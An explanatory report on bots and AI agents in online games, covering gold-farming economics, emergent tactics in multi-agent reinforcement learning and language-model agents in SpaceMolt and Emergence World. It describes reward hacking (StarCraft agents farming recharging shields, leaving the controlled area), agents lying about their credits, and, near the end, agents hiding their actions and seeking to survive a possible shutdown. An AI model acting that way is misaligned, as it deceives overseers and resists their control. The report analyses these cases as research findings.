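Blizzard's figures for World of Warcraft have the same limitation. In 2020, after a surge of bots in May, the company typically took action against 2,000 to 3,000 accounts a day, according to a statement on Wowhead. In October 2023, it took action against 203,026 accounts, or about 6,500 a day, according to Warcraft Tavern's *Recent Actions Against Exploitative Accounts* (2023). These figures may not cover the same versions of the game or the same offences, so they do not show that the number of bots doubled. In Wowhead's *Combating Botting and Exploitative Accounts in Season of Discovery Phase 2*, Blizzard's developers say that no online game will ever be completely free of malicious accounts.

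An even more tolerant view caused an outcry in 2024, after the investment firm CVC bought Jagex for £900 million. PC Gamer's *Old School RuneScape players revolt* reports that a source close to CVC had called bots "part of the RuneScape ecosystem" and spoken of an equilibrium between players and bots. Jagex responded that it had banned 7 million bots the year before. The source's remark is reasonable economics, since the number of bots does settle where profits disappear. But the developer can greatly change that number, as the invented example shows, and an equilibrium may still be bad for players.

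### Do bots harm the other players?

Bots can make prices rise or fall, depending on what they collect. A bot that kills monsters for coins adds currency to the game. In a faucet-drain economy, prices tend to rise if the game creates currency faster than it destroys it. Suppose fees and repairs destroy 20 million gold a day in the invented game. With 1,000 bots, the game creates 25 million a day, so the supply grows by 5 million. With 1,800 bots it grows by 13 million, and with none it shrinks by 5 million.

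*Botting industry in online multiplayer games* (Annila, Saari and Rintala, 2026) blames bots both for driving prices down to almost nothing and for causing massive inflation. Both can happen in the same game, but to different goods. A bot that mines ore and sells it to players, for example, makes ore cheaper without creating any currency.

Mises Institute's *Virtual Weimar* attributes 2012 inflation in the action game Diablo III to heavy bot activity combined with too few ways to remove gold from the game. One player complained that the price of a crafting material had risen from 150,000 gold to almost 300,000 in a day. That is an anecdote about one item, and the article names two causes, so it is difficult to say how much of the inflation came from bots.

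A flood of currency doesn't require many bots. In May 2026, someone used several accounts and exploited programming errors to create almost unlimited fuel in the space-trading game Prosperous Universe. Michi reports in *Under Attack*, the developer's account, that the game's automated fuel trader created roughly 10 billion in new currency during the attacks. Ultima Online's shopkeepers, by contrast, stopped buying shirts when they had too many. Much of the money disappeared when the developer deleted the attacker's accounts. One person apparently planned the scheme, so it was an attack, like Second Life's rings.

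Cheap goods help the players who buy them. RuneScape players often need huge amounts of material to raise a skill. *The Price Is Right*, an article on the RuneScape fan site Tip.It, notes that the number of players with the maximum level in a skill rose as commodity prices fell. It also suggests that prices would probably not recover by themselves, because players would keep cooking sharks at a loss to gain levels, much as Ultima Online's tailors kept making shirts.

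A power cut in Venezuela showed how much RuneScape players relied on farmed goods. Many Venezuelans collected items in the game for a living, and Mein-MMO's *If the power goes out in Venezuela* reports that dragon bones almost disappeared from the market when they could not play. These farmers were people, so the case is not direct evidence about bots, but a large ban wave removes supply in the same way. The price rises of 2026 therefore helped players who gathered those items themselves and hurt those who bought them.

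The case against bots is stronger on space and fairness. Bots that work around the clock occupy places where people want to play, as they did in EVE Online's asteroid belts. Cheaper ore does little for someone who enjoys mining. Gerhard told fans that half an hour of one person's play should be worth the same as half an hour of anyone else's. Gold selling also causes harm outside the game's economy. GM Grimmi blames EVE Online's currency sellers for credit card fraud and a series of hacked accounts.

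Some players credit bots with more organisation than the evidence supports. GamesRadar+'s *MMO community fears PvP bots have formed a "cartel"* describes Old School RuneScape players who suspect that bots in an area where players can kill one another file false reports against anyone who attacks them. If they do, the bots need not have agreed to it. An owner could add a line to the script that reports whoever killed the character, and every copy would do the same.

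## What do agents trained together learn that nobody intended?

Agents trained together in shared games have learned to barricade themselves in, ride on boxes and shoot at rivals over food, although nobody rewarded them for any of this. Such learned tactics can themselves surprise the people who built the game. A scripted agent, such as a typical gold-farming bot, follows the same rules however long it plays, so surprises come from how the rules combine or how many agents follow them.

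### How agents create problems for one another

In reinforcement learning, designers choose a reward, a number the agent receives when something they want happens, but don't tell it how to earn that reward. The agent starts by acting more or less at random. After each batch of play, the training program adjusts the agent's neural network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

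Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. Training aims for the highest total of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward 50 steps away counts for about 61% of its value. If γ is 0.9, it counts for about half a percent.

An agent that plays alone can run out of things to learn. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes a solitary player who tries to surround as much of a 19-by-19 board as possible with black stones. Once the player finds the best solution, which is to place stones all along the edge, there is nothing left to discover. If an opponent places white stones on the same board, the task becomes the game of Go.

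When one agent solves its problem, it creates a new one for the others. Leibo and colleagues call the resulting series of challenges an autocurriculum. The challenges don't have to get harder. For example, a thief might learn to leave by the left door, and a guard might learn to wait there. If the thief then switches to the right door, the two may keep alternating between the same two doors.

### Hide-and-seek

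In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained two teams of one to three agents each to play hide-and-seek. The simulated arena had walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes, and agents could grab objects or lock them in place. A round lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96. After that, each hider earned 1 point per step if the whole team was out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers' reward was the reverse. Agents earned nothing for touching a box or a ramp.

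| New strategy | Team | Rounds of training before it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | Early in training |
| Building forts from boxes and walls | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Using ramps to climb into the forts | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Locking the ramps at the edge of the arena | Hiders | About 110 million |
| Riding on boxes | Seekers | About 380 million |
| Locking all the boxes first | Hiders | About 458 million |

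The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which reports that the first four strategies did not surprise Baker and colleagues, who had expected the series to end when the hiders locked the ramps. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* says the team did not know its environment supported some of the strategies.

The unexpected fifth strategy, "box surfing", depended on two rules. Agents moved by applying a force to their own bodies, which worked whether or not they were touching the ground. They could also grab an object, which attached them to it. A seeker could therefore climb a locked ramp, step onto a box, grab it and push itself along, taking the box with it. A person standing on a cart can't do this, because pushing themselves forwards pushes the cart backwards.

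Box surfing comes from a simple interaction between rules, like climbing a wall on mines in Deus Ex. Someone could have worked it out on paper, but the people who built the arena didn't, and the agents needed about 270 million more rounds to find it.

Other tricks relied on errors in the simulated physics. Seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at a certain angle, according to Packt Hub's list of tricks from OpenAI's post. Hiders pushed ramps through the wall at a corner, out of the seekers' reach.

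In an early version, the playing area had no boundary, and hiders ran away behind a movable shield. Accounts differ on how often this happened. According to Packt Hub's list, it happened rarely, while Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results in machine learning, that the hiders would always win. In response, the team added walls and a 10-point penalty for going too far outside.

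The full series of six strategies also depended on a varied arena. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls and put one agent on each team, only two stages appeared, and the hiders used boxes as moving shields. Agents trained with much smaller batches of experience never learned to lock the ramps. The published series is based on three training runs.

The hiders' most surprising behaviour came in a variant in which seekers earned points by collecting food and hiders lost the same number. The team expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, while the seekers were still frozen at the start, two hiders pushed them into a corner and a third helped wall them in with boxes. The freeze was meant to give the hiders time to prepare, but agents could push one another, so the hiders could do this without exploiting an error in the physics.

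*AgentGarten* (2026) revisited the game with one hider and one seeker. These agents saw the arena only as generated images. They started with general knowledge and improved by reflecting on what they had tried. They developed similar strategies, including building shelters, using ramps and defending against ramps. This suggests that the strategies come from the game and not just from OpenAI's training method. It is weaker evidence that agents would invent them without prior knowledge, since these agents may already have known what a ramp is for.

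### Faulty worlds and faulty rewards

Dharna and colleagues distinguish two kinds of exploit. In one, the world has a flaw, such as a wall that lets ramps through. In the other, the world works as intended but the reward measures the wrong thing.

In a set of battles based on the strategy game StarCraft II, each soldier on a team was a separate learned agent. At first, the designers rewarded the agents for damaging the enemy, including the energy shields of a species called the Protoss, which recharge over time. The agents learned to let the shields recharge so they could damage them again. In a hypothetical case where an enemy has 100 points of health and 50 of shield, killing it at once earns 150 points of reward. Letting the shield recharge fully ten times, and draining it each time, earns another 500.

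In early experiments without these extra rewards, the agents learned to run out of the area where the researchers' software controlled them. StarCraft's own scripted AI then took over and fought quite competently, so the agents' results improved steadily and the researchers thought they were learning to fight. The designers fixed the problem by changing what happened at the area's boundary.

The two kinds overlap, as Dharna and colleagues concede. If the designers had instead penalised the agents for leaving the area, the same behaviour would have counted as a faulty reward. A more useful test for the events in this report is whether the behaviour would continue after the flaw was fixed. Box surfing would end if agents could push themselves only while standing on the ground. Hiders would still build forts after that fix, because seekers would still be looking for them.

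### Why the apple pickers started shooting

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, describes a conflict that involved no fault in the game world. In the game Gathering, two agents pick apples, which earn 1 point each and grow back after a set time. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove its rival from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, so an agent benefits from shooting only if it can pick more apples while its rival is away.

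The researchers trained agents for 40 million steps under different conditions. The agents fired most when apples grew back slowly and a hit kept the rival out for a long time. They fired less when apples were plentiful or a hit removed the rival only briefly.

An invented example shows why. Suppose aiming takes 10 steps, during which an agent picks no apples. When apples are scarce, two agents each pick 0.1 apples a step, and one agent alone would pick 0.2. When apples are plentiful, each agent picks 0.5 a step whether or not the other is there, because it can't move any faster.

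| Conditions | Apples gained while the rival is away | Apples lost while aiming |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce apples, rival away for 50 steps | 5 | 1 |
| Scarce apples, rival away for 5 steps | 0.5 | 1 |
| Plentiful apples, rival away for 50 steps | 0 | 5 |

Shooting is worthwhile only in the first case. An agent also loses time aiming before it gets the extra apples. This fits another result, that agents were more aggressive when they had a higher discount factor, which gave more weight to future rewards.

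Leibo and colleagues built the game to test whether scarcity would cause conflict, so the aggression was not very surprising. They also matched peaceful agents trained with plentiful apples against aggressive agents trained with few. Many of the results formed a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither attacks than if both attack. In a standard version, two peaceful players get 3 points each and two attackers get 1 each, while a lone attacker gets 4 and its victim gets nothing.

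Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack, a second game in which two wolves earned more for catching prey together. Leibo and colleagues think this is because larger networks were better at learning the harder behaviour in each game. Aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone.

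Later work suggests that self-interested agents need not end up fighting. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents trained independently kept betraying each other, but agents that accounted for how their actions would affect the other's learning discovered tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and betraying only a partner that had betrayed them.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) reports that even this special method is unnecessary. Agents trained with a wide range of partners learned to adapt to each one during play, so a partner could pressure them by how it responded. Two agents that could pressure each other came to cooperate. The result suggests that aggression depends on training partners as well as on scarcity, though it doesn't overturn the Gathering study, in which each agent learned alongside a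 single rival. Researchers can now compare methods on games of this kind using *SocialJax* (2025), a shared set of tests.

### What changes as populations grow

Gathering had two agents, and hide-and-seek had at most six. Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019) trained populations of up to 128 agents at once in *Neural MMO*, a world they modelled on large online games. Each agent earned 1 point for every tick it stayed alive. Agents needed food and water, and they could attack one another and steal both.

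The number of agents matters because food grows back slowly. Each agent uses one unit of food per tick. A forest tile provides five units and then has a 2.5% chance of growing back each tick, which takes 40 ticks on average. A tile therefore provides about one unit every eight ticks, so each agent needs at least eight tiles. At that rate, 16 agents need at least 128 tiles, but 128 agents need at least 1,024, so many of them have to look farther away.

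The agents spread out as their numbers grew. Suarez and colleagues divided some populations into "species", each with its own neural network. With eight species, different species settled in different parts of the map, while a population with only one species tended to follow one long path. The researchers had hoped that competition would lead to exploration and specialisation, so these results were more a successful prediction than an accident.

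The researchers also put agents from different experiments into one world, as game companies do when they merge servers. Agents trained in larger populations always survived longer. However, those populations also had more species, so the comparison doesn't show whether population size or the number of species made the difference. Training in larger populations clearly improved exploration on a fixed map, but the effect was much weaker when the map changed, because small populations then explored well too.

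Suarez and colleagues made new agents immune for 15 ticks because players in games for people sometimes wait where newcomers appear and kill them immediately. They also warn that competition only magnifies what a world already offers, so adding agents to a dull world won't produce interesting behaviour.

In *Neural MMO v1.3*, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2020) again found that agents trained with simple learning methods explored and specialised. *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (2023) added trade and equipment. The 16 competing teams still had 128 agents in all, although the software can hold more than 1,000.

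A much larger experiment, *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025), used evolution instead of rewards. It simulated more than 60,000 agents on a grid of over a million squares. An agent that collected enough resources could produce a copy of itself with small random changes to its neural network. Agents with a compass evolved to make long trips inland for food, and agents that could see became better at finding food and attacking others. These behaviours appeared less reliably in small worlds, and some did not appear at all. A small test can therefore miss what happens at full size, as the alpha test of Ultima Online did.

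One of the resources, biomass, circulated in a closed loop, like the wool in Ultima Online. Agents could hold only a limited amount, and whatever they carried returned to the ground when they died. Ultima Online lacked this safeguard, so players could take wool out of circulation by filling their houses with shirts.

### Learned agents among human players

Laboratory results are an uncertain guide to online games. None of these three early experiments included human players. Hide-and-seek and Gathering reset after each short round, so only the agents' training carried over, whereas changes in a persistent world accumulate. The agents also practised far more than they could in a live game. If each round of hide-and-seek took one minute, 380 million rounds played back to back would take more than 700 years.

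The hide-and-seek agents all shared one neural network, and the Neural MMO agents shared networks in groups of up to 16. Players in a commercial game might bring agents with very different training. Baker and colleagues still found all six strategies when each hide-and-seek agent had its own network, though training took longer. Published examples may also be more striking than typical results. Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 stories because they were surprising, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often training produces nothing unexpected.

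Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent trained by reinforcement learning, races against people in Gran Turismo 7. Sony AI (2025) announced its addition to the game's Custom Race mode in March 2025, and Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy, Five Years On* (2026) describes it as a permanent feature of a game played by millions. The developers turned on tyre wear and fuel consumption during training so that the agent would learn to deal with them, although GTPlanet's *Gran Turismo Sophy Learns Tire Management and Fuel Consumption* says in its headline that these skills surprised the team. None of these accounts describes an unplanned collective event.

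In Rocket League, a game of football with cars, people used learned agents to cheat. *Gamers Are Using AI to Cheat in Rocket League* reports that a bot called Nexto had played against itself for about 250,000 hours. Its makers rewarded it for things like its speed and distance from the ball, and estimated that it played as well as the top 1% of human players. They had built it for fun and learning, but in late 2022 others adapted it for ranked matches, according to PC Gamer's *Psyonix unleashes 'banwave' against the Rocket League bot menace*.

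PC Gamer's *Uh oh, people are now using AI to cheat in Rocket League* reports that the studio, Psyonix, said only "a small number of players" were doing this. Psyonix later banned some of them. In an undated Insider Gaming article, the professional player Vatira still complains that bots are spoiling ranked matches, though he doesn't say whether they are learned or scripted. The case is closer to gold farming than to hide-and-seek, because training made Nexto good at the game, but people decided where to use it, and the damage depended on how many people used it.

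A similar bot reached the top of the rankings in ChoomBattler, a fan-made online card game, after training on millions of matches against itself. According to Playground.ru's *Нейросеть стала финальным боссом игры*, the developers became suspicious when an account won 92 of 97 matches, nearly all within a day and without a break for sleep. They removed it from the rankings but didn't ban its owner. They made the bot an official opponent that anyone could challenge in unranked matches, and gave a badge to players who beat it. It has since won about 97% of its matches, although it sees only the cards that a human player in its place would see.

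## What have language-model agents done in shared worlds?

Language-model agents have rescued stranded ships, built a religion around a space relic and committed hundreds of simulated crimes. Unlike reward-trained agents, they start with broad knowledge of how people behave and written instructions from whoever runs them. Those instructions, and the scripts that many owners run alongside the model, explain much of what looks spontaneous. The main example is SpaceMolt, the space-trading game for AI agents.

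### How an agent plays SpaceMolt

An agent's program sends the language model a description of the situation and a list of commands, such as travel, mine or sell. The program passes the model's choice to the server, then sends the model the result and asks for the next move. The game SpaceMolt allows one action per ten-second tick.

When SpaceMolt launched, agents had to keep a connection open and write every command in a fixed format. SpaceMolt soon added the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of presenting commands to a model as tools. An experimental version then merged more than 60 commands into 11, which cut the instructions an agent had to read by about two-thirds.

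Keeping an agent playing is harder, because a chatbot answers once and then waits. In *SpaceMolt*, a blog post about creating the game, Langworth recommends a loop that sends the same prompt repeatedly. By default, an agent first asks its owner what kind of player to be, such as a trader or a pirate, and the owner can interrupt with new orders at any time. Owners clearly do more than watch, although the full headline of PC Gamer's *This space MMO was coded by AI, is played by AI* says that is all people can do.

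A model can process only a limited amount of text and has no memory of a session after it ends, so agents in SpaceMolt keep a "captain's log" of their goals and progress. One agent, GentleCorsair, posts almost the same introduction at the start of each session. The game's developers describe such habits as personalities, but a model that gets the same prompt and has no memory of the last session would be expected to repeat itself.

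Calls to a language model also cost money, so owners of large fleets leave routine work to scripts. Brocktree, the owner of about 200 agents, gives newcomers this advice in SpaceMolt's *Operator Spotlight* (2026): "Scripts are cheaper than tokens." (Tokens are the pieces of text that model companies charge for.)

### The stations that kept bidding

On 13 February 2026, SpaceMolt opened an exchange where players could post offers to buy and sell. A few days later, the developers gave every space station an automated manager with a million credits. SpaceMolt's *We Built an Economy in Six Days* (2026) explains that these managers are scripted agents with simple rules. Each manager orders what its station's facilities need, such as ore for a refinery, and offers a higher price if the shortage gets worse. It also sells whatever the facilities produce.

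Some facilities needed materials that no player could make yet, such as quantum-stabilized alloy, and the managers placed large orders for them at generous prices. An open order ties up the money that will pay for it. Within a day, 80% of every station's assets were locked up, leaving only 20% for the ore that players were actually mining.

Raising an offer makes sense if someone will produce the goods at a higher price, but if nobody can make them, it only locks up more money. The credits still existed but had stopped circulating, like the wool in Ultima Online's stored shirts.

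The developers fixed this by making managers halve any order that stays unfilled for long enough and spend the freed money elsewhere. In the example, three halvings would free 700,000 of the 800,000 locked credits. The developers also split orders into tiers, with a high price for a minimum stock and lower prices for anything extra, and money was moving again within hours.

Language models had little to do with this failure, since human miners would have had the same trouble selling ore to a station with no money available to buy it.

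The developers set some of the prices in the game, although they also write that they set none. When the exchange opened, computer-controlled traders at five stations bought common ores and sold basic equipment at fixed prices. For several days, the developers also used their own agent, DriftMiner-7, to buy ore that nobody else wanted. Players' trades determined many prices, but the developers had put a floor under the prices of the most basic goods.

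Scripted characters caused trouble again later in 2026. SpaceMolt describes a captain who used a single ship to capture the flagships of all nine pirate bosses, then their backup ships, and mailed some of the ships back to the wrong pirates. The developers then changed how pirates build, crew and fuel their fleets.

### Rescue after two failed designs

Agents often run out of fuel in remote systems, where they can do little except look around and post on the forum. The developers first tried to create a market for help, in which a stranded player could pay to post a rescue mission at a nearby station. A rescuer would fly out with a fuel pump, refill the tank and collect the reward. According to SpaceMolt, agents instead arrived without a pump, threw some fuel cells overboard and flew away without claiming the reward.

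The second design dropped the reward. A distress call now gives a mission to every player within a few jumps. This worked better, and rescues became a regular practice. One faction, End of Line, has numbered its rescue requests past 1,500, and one of its members, WALL-E, made more than 50 automated deliveries in a day.

The developers call this culture organic and point out that language models are trained to be helpful assistants. This training is plausibly part of the explanation, since a model that usually does what people ask will probably respond to a request for fuel, and it does not get bored on long flights. But the distress call also adds the request to the agent's list of missions, where agents normally find suggestions for what to do next. WALL-E may make its deliveries only because someone once wrote a delivery script.

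The developers did not design the organisation, with its dedicated faction, numbered requests and coordination on the forum. They could test how much of the helping depends on the missions by removing the missions for a week and counting how many agents still answer a plea on the forum.

The developers also taught the game's pirates to send fake distress calls in the name of a real player who had recently been nearby. The developers say rescuers fall for this every time, which suggests that many agents respond to the calls without checking who sent them.

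### A religion from one model

SpaceMolt's developers wrote a quest about the Array, an ancient relic that studies a signal from deep space. A faction called the Cult of the Signal built a theology around it, and one forum thread on the subject has more than 500 replies. The quest requires 20 players to have accepted a mission, though not necessarily at the same time. The agents concluded that all 20 had to be there at once and began to organise a gathering.

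The Cult formed before the quest's story existed, or at about the same time, so its ideas looked prophetic to other players. The developers' simpler explanation is that Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote the quest and a separate copy of Claude founded the Cult. Two copies of one model, given similar subjects, can easily produce similar stories without any contact. A Claude model also drafted the post that reports these events, which may have made the story more dramatic.

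A thousand copies of a language model in a shared world may reach the same odd conclusion just because they had the same training. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of an outside cause than the same agreement among a thousand people who reached the conclusion independently.

The gathering had one physical effect. As investigators arrived, the satisfaction rating of a nearby station fell to 0%, probably because they used up its supplies, though the developers are not certain of the cause. Agents took the fall as a sign that the station was "activating". Members of four factions then shipped in circuit boards, water and other goods, and raised the rating to 80% in about six hours. If the visitors did drain the station, this comes fairly close to an unplanned collective event, because none of them could have done it alone and apparently nobody meant to.

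### What one owner can do

Much of SpaceMolt's activity can depend on one person. The owner of the Kurarin fleet, for example, blew up its ships to collect free equipment. The developers presumably meant the equipment to help players recover from a loss, but it made losing a ship profitable. When the developers closed this loophole, the owner had the fleet's accounts kill one another to earn combat experience.

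The fleet then stopped playing, and the number of events in the game fell by 56% overnight, according to SpaceMolt's *Month Two* (2026). The fleet had just over 100 accounts, when 1,100 to 1,400 were usually online. If activity from other accounts did not change, one owner had produced more than half of all events with at most about a tenth of the accounts online.

Other patterns trace back to single owners. One person owned fifteen agents named after gods, which appeared in the same month, moved in groups and traded with one another. In another case, accounts with names like myCrystalMiner1 destroyed themselves and came back 634 times in a day. The developers never learned whether this was a plan, a test or a broken script.

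The game's wealth statistics are hard to interpret because they count accounts, and one person can own many. The developers report that the richest 10% of players held 83% of the wealth in March and 89% in April, which they say will seem familiar to anyone who has played EVE Online. But suppose one person owns all 200 accounts in a game and keeps 10 million credits on one of them and 1,000 on each of the others. The statistics would show half a percent of players holding 98% of the wealth, even though it all belongs to the same person. Brocktree's fleet works somewhat like this, since every item it mines or makes passes through one stationary agent.

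An owner's absence can affect the outcome as much as the owner's plans. A faction called NZOA stockpiled more than 17,000 units of copper in an attempt to control the market. Its leader then went offline for 25 days, presumably because someone had stopped running its program. Another member failed to hold the operation together, and the monopoly collapsed.

### The wrecked station

In late August 2026, a ship called AetherWraith wrecked Ironlight Crossroads, the home station of the faction Ironlight Combine. The station was one of the first that players had built, according to SpaceMolt's *The Site Got a Console. The Galaxy Got Bigger* (2026). Over the next 23 hours, Ironlight spent 196.6 million credits, almost sixteen times its average of 12.35 million for the three previous 23-hour periods.

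SpaceMolt's *AetherWraith Wrecked a Station. Then the Economy Moved* (2026) breaks down Ironlight's spending. Ironlight spent the most, 90 million credits, on licences from the Solarian Empire to build four types of warship. It spent another 68.1 million on 76 facilities and six upgrades, most of them for defence, and 24.8 million on goods from the public market. Only about an eighth of the total was therefore spent in direct competition with other buyers. Without the licences, Ironlight's spending would have risen eight- to ninefold.

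Ironlight had also been a major seller. After the attack it kept its own components and bought more, so the market lost a supplier and gained a customer. The effect on prices was surprisingly limited:

| Goods | What happened to the price |
|---|---|
| Aluminium ore | More than doubled, even leaving out Ironlight's own purchases |
| Titanium, darksteel and sensor arrays | Rose |
| Steel plate | The average more than doubled, but other buyers paid about the same as before |
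| 126 actively traded goods, taken together | Generally flat or slightly lower for other buyers |

An invented example shows how the seemingly contradictory steel plate result can happen. Sellers offer 1,000 plates at 10 credits each, another 1,000 at 20 and another 1,000 at 40. Ironlight buys all 3,000 for 70,000 credits. Miners and refineries then restock the cheapest offer, and other players buy 1,000 plates at 10. In total, 4,000 plates have sold for 80,000 credits, an average of 20 each, although nobody except Ironlight paid more than 10.

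Some of the licence money also returned to the market. The funds of the five Solarian stations grew by about 23.8 million credits, almost all of it in new orders for goods. The developers concede that they cannot attribute all of this growth to Ironlight. They compared one day with only three others, so ordinary variation may account for part of it.

The developers say they scripted none of this, though they wrote the rules that pay licence fees into an empire's treasury and let treasuries fund the stations' orders. Ironlight presumably chose what to build. The unplanned part is the effect on people outside the fight, such as a trader who found that the price of aluminium had doubled. By the three tests, this is probably an unplanned collective event, but a fairly small one, since most prices hardly moved and the whole market was quieter than usual.

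In an earlier, clearer case of rules interacting, AetherWraith destroyed a quarter of Brocktree's fleet in two hours. Brocktree's miners had a rule to fly over and help when a pirate attacked another miner nearby, and AetherWraith used it to draw them in. As a hypothetical example, if a pirate can beat five miners at a time but not ten, a rule that sends them in fives will lose them all. Brocktree now puts enough miners in each place to defend themselves.

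### Emergence World

In SpaceMolt, thousands of agents with unknown instructions play in a game that changes every day. The startup Emergence AI ran a more controlled experiment. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of a simulated town, each with ten agents and more than 40 places to visit. The copies had the same roles, rules and starting resources. In each of four copies, a single language model played all ten agents, while in the fifth, four models shared the roles.

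Each town ran for 15 days. Agents could choose from more than 120 actions, such as writing a blog, proposing a law, hugging someone or setting fire to a building. They needed credits to restore their energy. They started with three and could win more by persuading the others to vote for their achievements. An agent died if its energy ran out or if the others voted to remove it.

The table combines figures from Akkil and colleagues with those in Emergence AI's own report, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. A crime is a successful punch, theft or arson. A confirmed deception is a false statement that the researchers checked against the simulation's records.

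| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | 0 |
| All four models | 3 | 352 | 12 |

Accounts of the experiment differ on who committed the 683 crimes. The company's report attributes all of them to the Gemini town, as does Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds*, which lists 111 arsons and 507 physical conflicts there. OECD's *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, instead describes both Claude and Gemini as maintaining order.

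Grok got most of the attention. The headline of Angelo (2026), *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, says that Grok committed 180 crimes and went extinct within four days. But the Grok town's 183 crimes in four days and the other town's 683 in 15 days both come to about 46 a day, so the two towns had about the same crime rate while their agents were alive. The crimes did not directly kill anyone in the Grok town, because agents died only of exhaustion or by a vote. Theft may have contributed to deaths from exhaustion, since a victim without credits could not restore its energy.

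GPT-5-mini's low crime count is no great achievement, because its agents did very little of anything, including what they needed to do to survive.

Claude's agents committed no crimes but told the most confirmed lies, 18 in all. Typically, an agent announced that it had no credits and would shut down unless someone sent it one, although the records showed that it had credits left. The total overstates how often agents lied, because the researchers counted each message once for every agent that received it. They estimate that all 29 suspicious messages in the Claude town, including 11 from declared experiments on the spread of false claims, came from about six episodes.

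The researchers had first used another language model to search for deception, but it was often wrong. They could confirm deception in only 12 of the 28 messages it flagged in the mixed town. In some of the others, an agent had truthfully accused a neighbour of theft or arson. Agents also talked about corruption far more than they practised it. Those in the Grok town alone made about 25 offers to buy votes, but the researchers could confirm only two such deals in all five towns, and no completed bribes.

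### Did the agents choose crime?

Emergence AI gave the agents the means to commit crimes and, to some extent, a reason. Every agent had to maintain its "Influence", and its instructions listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to do so, while adding that physical violence was criminal. Emergence AI described arson as an extreme criminal act, to be used only if the character was "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Akkil and colleagues say they included such actions to create moral dilemmas.

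Some roles pushed agents further in the same direction. The "conflict mediator", an agent called Anchor, was instructed that complacency was the enemy and that it should create real stakes through means such as physical confrontations. Within hours of the Grok town's start, Anchor punched another agent and shouted about punching the complacency out. It followed one of its instructions almost word for word and ignored the other, rather than drifting away from them over many days.

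The comparison between models is still informative, because all of them received the same contradictory instructions. Claude's agents avoided violence, while Gemini's and Grok's often did not. But it's unclear how reliable the differences are. Emergence AI ran each version "several times" but published figures from only one run of each. It says exact numbers varied between runs but the general outcomes were consistent.

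The published numbers also conflict. The company's report gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the breakdown by agent in the research paper adds up to 237. The same breakdown lists 28 arsons for an agent called Flora, while another passage gives 56. These discrepancies make small differences between the towns hard to trust, though they don't change the overall picture.

### Do agents pick up bad habits from one another?

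The company claims that safe agents learned unsafe behaviour from their neighbours. Kade, a Claude agent, committed no offences in 1,826 actions in the Claude town. In the mixed town, it threatened Flora once and stole from Flora twice in 4,122 actions.

Kade's record alone is weak evidence of a change. At a rate of three offences in 4,122 actions, we would expect about 1.3 in 1,826 actions, and chance would produce none about a quarter of the time. The other nine Claude agents in the Claude town also committed no crimes, so the difference is probably real, but it does not show that Kade had learned new norms. Flora had burned down Kade's home twice, and Kade retaliated only against Flora. Nobody burned anything in the Claude town, so Kade did not face that provocation there.

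Akkil and colleagues also report an effect in the opposite direction. Grok's agents committed offences in 4.6% of their actions when they had a town to themselves, but in only 0.4% in the mixed town. The researchers suggest that calmer neighbours restrained Grok's agents. Another possible reason is that Grok had different roles in the mixed town. In the Grok town, the first fights involved Anchor, Flora and an agent called Blackbox. In the mixed town, Gemini played Anchor and Flora, while Grok played Blackbox and two less confrontational roles.

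Kade offended in 3.6% of its actions when Grok played it in the Grok town, and in 0.07% when Claude played it in the mixed town. The researchers cite this difference to show that the model matters more than the role, but the neighbours differed as well as the model. Rotating the roles among the models over many runs could separate the effects of model, role and neighbours.

Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off, which Akkil and colleagues think may reflect restraint developing among the agents. A simpler explanation is that the worst offenders were gone. Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, committed 91% of the offences in the breakdown by agent. Seven of the ten agents died during the run, including Mira, which had cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

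Emergence AI sells systems of autonomous agents to businesses. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, told Verdict that no amount of safeguards within a model would keep such systems predictable, and that they need a separate layer with mathematically proven limits. He may be right, but his company has an interest in that conclusion. This experiment can't establish it, because it did not test a separate safety layer and the Claude town had no crimes in 15 days.

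### The second season

A second experiment was under way in July, according to Journal du Net's *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026). Emergence AI released the results of Emergence World 2 on 15 September 2026. Barkley (2026) reports in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* that the experiment used seven identical worlds, ran for 16 days and included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. This time the researchers staged shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns.

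The company says agents believed false information without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. The agents also developed a way of talking that human observers found hard to follow, and tried to hide what they were doing. When they believed people might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive.

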